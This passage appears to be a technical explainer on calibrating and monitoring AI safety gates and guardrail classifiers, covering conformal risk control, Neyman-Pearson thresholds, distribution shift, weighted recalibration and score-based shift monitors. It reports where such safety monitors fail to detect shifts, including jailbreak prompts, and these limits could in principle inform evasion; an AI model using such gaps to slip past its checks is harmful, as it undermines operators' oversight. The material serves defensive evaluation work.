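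### Control on average and control with high probability

The 5% miss rate in conformal risk control is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. The threshold set from any one sample may give the gate a true miss rate above or below 5%. With 199 examples and 9 misses, the true rate is between about 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of possible samples, and it exceeds 5% for about 46% of them.

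An operator who needs more certainty can use the rule that Tong, Feng and Li (2016) give in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. It limits the probability of choosing a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. They present it for whichever type of error matters most, which for a safety gate is usually a miss. They also tested simpler methods on 1,000 simulated datasets. When they chose each threshold so that the error rate in the sample was at most 5%, only about half of the thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

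The simplest version allows no misses, so the threshold is the lowest score among the unsafe examples. The true miss rate exceeds 5% only if all n examples score above the point below which 5% of unsafe inputs fall. The probability of this is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which first drops below 5% when n is 59. For a miss-rate limit of 1%, the probability is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, and the operator needs 299 examples.

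With more examples, the rule can allow some misses. If δ is the accepted probability of exceeding the limit, the operator may allow M misses as long as

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}\le\delta$$

The left side is the chance of seeing M or fewer misses in n examples if the true miss rate is exactly α. The table gives the number of unsafe examples each rule requires, with δ set to 5% for the Neyman-Pearson rule.

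| Misses allowed | 5% limit, on average | 5% limit, with 95% confidence | 1% limit, on average | 1% limit, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 | 39 | 93 | 199 | 473 |
| 4 | 99 | 181 | 499 | 913 |

With 199 examples and a 5% limit, the Neyman-Pearson rule allows 4 misses, while control on average allows 9. The Neyman-Pearson rule therefore sets a lower threshold, which blocks more safe inputs. Control on average suits an operator who resets thresholds often or runs many gates, because high and low miss rates partly cancel out. The stricter rule is safer for a single threshold that will stay in place for a year, because there are no other thresholds to offset a high miss rate.

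Separate guarantees for each category need more data. Suppose an operator wants 95% confidence that none of ten unsafe categories has a miss rate above 5%. Dividing the 5% chance that the guarantee fails equally among the categories leaves 0.5% for each, so the no-miss rule needs 104 examples per category, or 1,040 in total.

Checking an existing threshold can take more data still, because the operator has to show from the sample that the true error rate is below the limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often such a check succeeds for systems that answer only when confident. With a 10% limit on wrong answers and a true error rate of 5%, 179 answered examples give an 80% chance of passing. For the same chance in each of fifty groups, the operator needs 450 examples per group. If the true error rate is 9%, the operator needs 13,407 per group, because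 an error rate just under the limit is hard to tell from one just over it.

### Limiting the miss rate or the harm per input

A pure base-rate shift doesn't change the miss rate, so a limit on the miss rate still holds.

Some systems limit a different quantity. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply conformal risk control to an AI agent that operates a phone. A trained model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score, and the system carries out the action only if the score is low enough. An error is an action that is harmful and that the system carries out, and the limit applies to the share of such errors among all proposed actions. For a gate, the equivalent is the harm per input,

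$$\text{harm per input}=\pi\times\text{miss rate}$$

where π is the base rate. Suppose a gate misses 20% of unsafe inputs. At a base rate of 5%, harm per input is 1%. If the base rate rises to 20% and the gate works exactly as before, it is 4%, and a 1% limit fails. At a base rate of 0.5%, a gate that blocks nothing at all would meet the same limit.

Feng and colleagues write that a 1% limit keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own, but their formula divides by all proposed actions. If the agent carries out only half of the proposed actions on its own, up to 2% of those it carries out could be harmful.

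Precision also depends on the base rate. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease precision, so the basic form of conformal risk control can't guarantee it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to error measures that are non-monotonic in this way.

### What exchangeability rules out

Both rules assume that the examples used to set the threshold and the inputs the gate later receives are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. A limit on the miss rate requires exchangeability only among unsafe inputs.

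| Change | Does the limit on misses still hold? | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate changes | Yes | None needed |
| New kinds of unsafe input appear | Not necessarily | New unsafe examples, or weights |
| The definition of unsafe widens | Not necessarily | Relabel stored examples and set the threshold again |
| A new encoder replaces the old one | Not necessarily | Rescore stored examples and set the threshold again |

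If a gate misses 5% of unsafe inputs, and a new kind that it always misses then replaces a tenth of all unsafe inputs, the miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. The average miss rate can exceed its limit by at most the total variation distance between the old and new unsafe inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any group of inputs, and here it is 10%. An operator can't measure it without examples from the new traffic.

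Exchangeability can fail even without distribution shift if the operator collects the unsafe examples badly, for instance only from images the gate has already blocked. Near-copies are also a problem, because a hundred frames from one video carry much less information than a hundred unrelated images.

### Certificates under controlled shifts

Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, and trained classifiers that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. They aimed for at least 90% of the answers to be correct, so the study measures the accuracy of answers rather than a miss rate.

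The first kind of shift increased the share of requests that the assistant was not built to handle, which was 6.25% in the original pool. When that share reached 30%, the old thresholds gave right answers only 75.3% of the time. This base-rate shift broke the guarantee because the guarantee covered right and wrong answers together.

In the second kind, the requests stayed the same, but the researchers turned some confident, correct answers into errors. Something similar would happen to a gate if its operator changed the definition of "unsafe".

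| Shift | Repair | Answers that were right | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% unsuitable requests | Weights from the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% unsuitable requests | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Changed outcomes, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Changed outcomes, 10% severity | New labels | – | 0% |

With weights from the true shares, the system met the target again but answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated weights, it answered more requests but missed the target. Weights based on the inputs can't help when the outcomes change but the inputs don't. New labels worked at 5% severity, but at 10% no threshold passed the check in any repetition, so the system answered no requests.

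A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected changed outcomes of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. By then, the system would already have served many of the wrong answers.

### Weighting old examples to resemble new traffic

Weighted conformal prediction tries to repair a threshold without new labels. Each stored example gets a weight w equal to its probability in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the rule to use these weights. For a new input with weight w<sub>new</sub>, the gate uses the highest threshold that satisfies

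$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{missed}}w_i+w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i+w_{\text{new}}}\le\alpha$$

When every weight is 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. Suppose 20 of 199 unsafe examples are paintings and the rest are photographs, but half of the unsafe images in the new traffic are paintings. Each painting then has a weight of about 5 and each photograph about 0.56. If the next image is a painting, a 5% limit allows the gate to miss either one stored painting or nine stored photographs. The threshold therefore depends mostly on how the 20 paintings score.

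The guarantee holds if the weights are correct and the same input would still get the same label. The operator has to estimate the weights. Feng and colleagues propose counting how often each phone app appears in the old and new data, and capping extreme weights. Counting is simple here because the categories are known. For images or free text, the usual method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones by their embeddings, then turn its output into weights.

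Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this method can stop working without warning. Leong tested four trained text classifiers, two small models based on DeBERTa and two larger generative models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Their embeddings contain 768 to 4,096 numbers. For three of the four, the classifier that compared old with new inputs separated them perfectly. It therefore gave every old example no chance of having come from the new traffic, so each received the minimum weight of 0.1. As a result, the old examples all counted equally, as they had before the repair.

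A classifier can separate almost any two groups when it has a few hundred training examples and many more dimensions than examples. Leong showed this with one of the small models by splitting embeddings from the same source into two random groups. The classifier sorted 94% of its training examples correctly, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53, close to chance. CLIP embeddings have 512 or 768 dimensions, so an operator who estimates weights from a few hundred images should expect the same problem.

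Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which they vary most. The new inputs in this test were jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into harmful answers. The repair's target was 90% coverage, meaning that the system's set of possible labels should include the true label for 90% of inputs.

| Classifier | Coverage without weights | With weights from 32 dimensions |
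|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.5% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 69.0% | 89.5% |

At 64 dimensions the weights for ShieldGemma became uniform again, and at 128 they did so for both models.

The recovery in coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. A system can raise coverage by answering "safe or unsafe" more often, and Leong did not measure how often the systems gave that answer. All the old examples were safe and all the new ones unsafe, so more than the mix of inputs had changed. For Llama Guard, the uneven weights made the 300 old examples only about as informative as 20 equally weighted ones. Reducing the dimensions made the weights informative again but did not restore the theoretical guarantee.

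### Watching the stream of scores

Leong's monitor looks for a shift by comparing recent scores with a fixed reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D=\max_x\,\bigl|F_{\text{recent}}(x)-F_{\text{reference}}(x)\bigr|$$

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the last 100 are below 0.2, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a level that it rarely reached in 50 streams without a shift.

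Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other collections: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singaporean English, prompts inside long texts, jailbreaks from public databases, and prompts with machine-generated suffixes. Testing each collection with the four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 tests.

The monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 shifted streams (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm only after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without a change. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, so the 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 inputs. Averages for each classifier and shift ranged from 23.5 inputs for DeBERTa on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singaporean English.

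These streams switched completely from one collection to another, which is easier to detect than a gradual change. In a simulation that mixed shifted inputs with ordinary ones, the monitor caught at least 80% of cases only once shifted inputs made up 20% of the stream, and detection took an average of 365 inputs. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4% but needed about 930 inputs. A rise in a gate's base rate from 1% to 3% would probably not trigger the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor.

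Ordinary variety in the traffic also causes false alarms. Leong set the alarm level on one source of harmless prompts, then tested DeBERTa on a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the level on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream in one run on mixed traffic, but in another run its false-alarm rate was almost unchanged at 6.6%. Leong did not resolve the difference.

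In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) monitored a stream for a narrower change, the arrival of an unknown type of attack. They detected 46% of unseen sources with a short window and 65% with a method that used the whole history.

### A change in scores is not a loss of accuracy

In Leong's streams, the prompts before the change were harmless and those after it were mostly harmful. A good classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so many of the alarms may have sounded because the classifier was working. The long texts show this problem more clearly. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples. The monitor still detected the change, although most of the shortened texts were harmless.

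Accuracy can also fall while the scores stay the same, for example when the operator widens the definition of unsafe. The monitor can't detect a new kind of unsafe image if it gets the same scores as safe ones. The label-free check after model updates avoids some of this ambiguity because only the model changes, not the inputs.

Another approach uses a second model to predict, from the input and the gate's decision, whether the decision was right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested this in *CorrectGuard* on three text guardrails, for cases where privacy rules prevent people from reading users' inputs. They held out each of 13 datasets in turn and gave the second model labelled examples only from the other 12.

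The guardrail Granite Guardian was right 58% of the time on average. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples correctly judged 84% of the guardrail's decisions, and it did better than always trusting the guardrail on 11 of the 13 datasets. For another guardrail, Qwen3Guard, the gain over always trusting it was 9 to 11 percentage points, but always trusting it was at least as good on 5 to 7 of the datasets.

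Such a model can help choose which decisions a person should review, where the rules allow that, but it is much less useful for measuring a low rate of misses. If 1% of inputs are unsafe and the gate misses a fifth of them, its misses make up 0.2% of all inputs. The GPT-5.4 judges misjudged about 16% to 24% of decisions, so their errors would far outnumber the misses the operator wants to count.

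### How many labels a rare problem needs

An operator therefore still needs people to label a random sample of the new traffic. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the base rate, because both rules depend on the number of unsafe examples. The table shows how many random inputs people must label, on average, to find enough unsafe examples.

| Base rate | 59 unsafe examples | 199 unsafe examples | 299 unsafe examples |
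|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | 1,990 | 2,990 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 19,900 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 59,000 | 199,000 | 299,000 |

These are averages, so a sample can by chance contain too few unsafe examples. At a base rate of 1%, an operator who wants a 95% chance of finding at least 59 needs about 7,200 labels.

Checking only the inputs the gate passed can be misleading. If a reviewer labels 299 random passed inputs and finds none unsafe, the operator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of passed inputs are unsafe. But if only 1% of all traffic is unsafe, a gate that blocks nothing could pass this check.

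Labelling more of the high-scoring inputs reduces the work when the limit on the miss rate is loose. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unsafe and that 90% of those are in the highest-scoring tenth of all inputs. About 9% of the inputs in that tenth are then unsafe, so a reviewer finds 59 unsafe examples after about 660 labels, instead of about 5,900 with random sampling. These examples are enough to estimate the threshold for a 20% or 30% miss rate. The threshold for a 5% miss rate lies in the other nine-tenths of inputs, so the reviewer has to search there too, where only about 1 in 900 inputs is unsafe.
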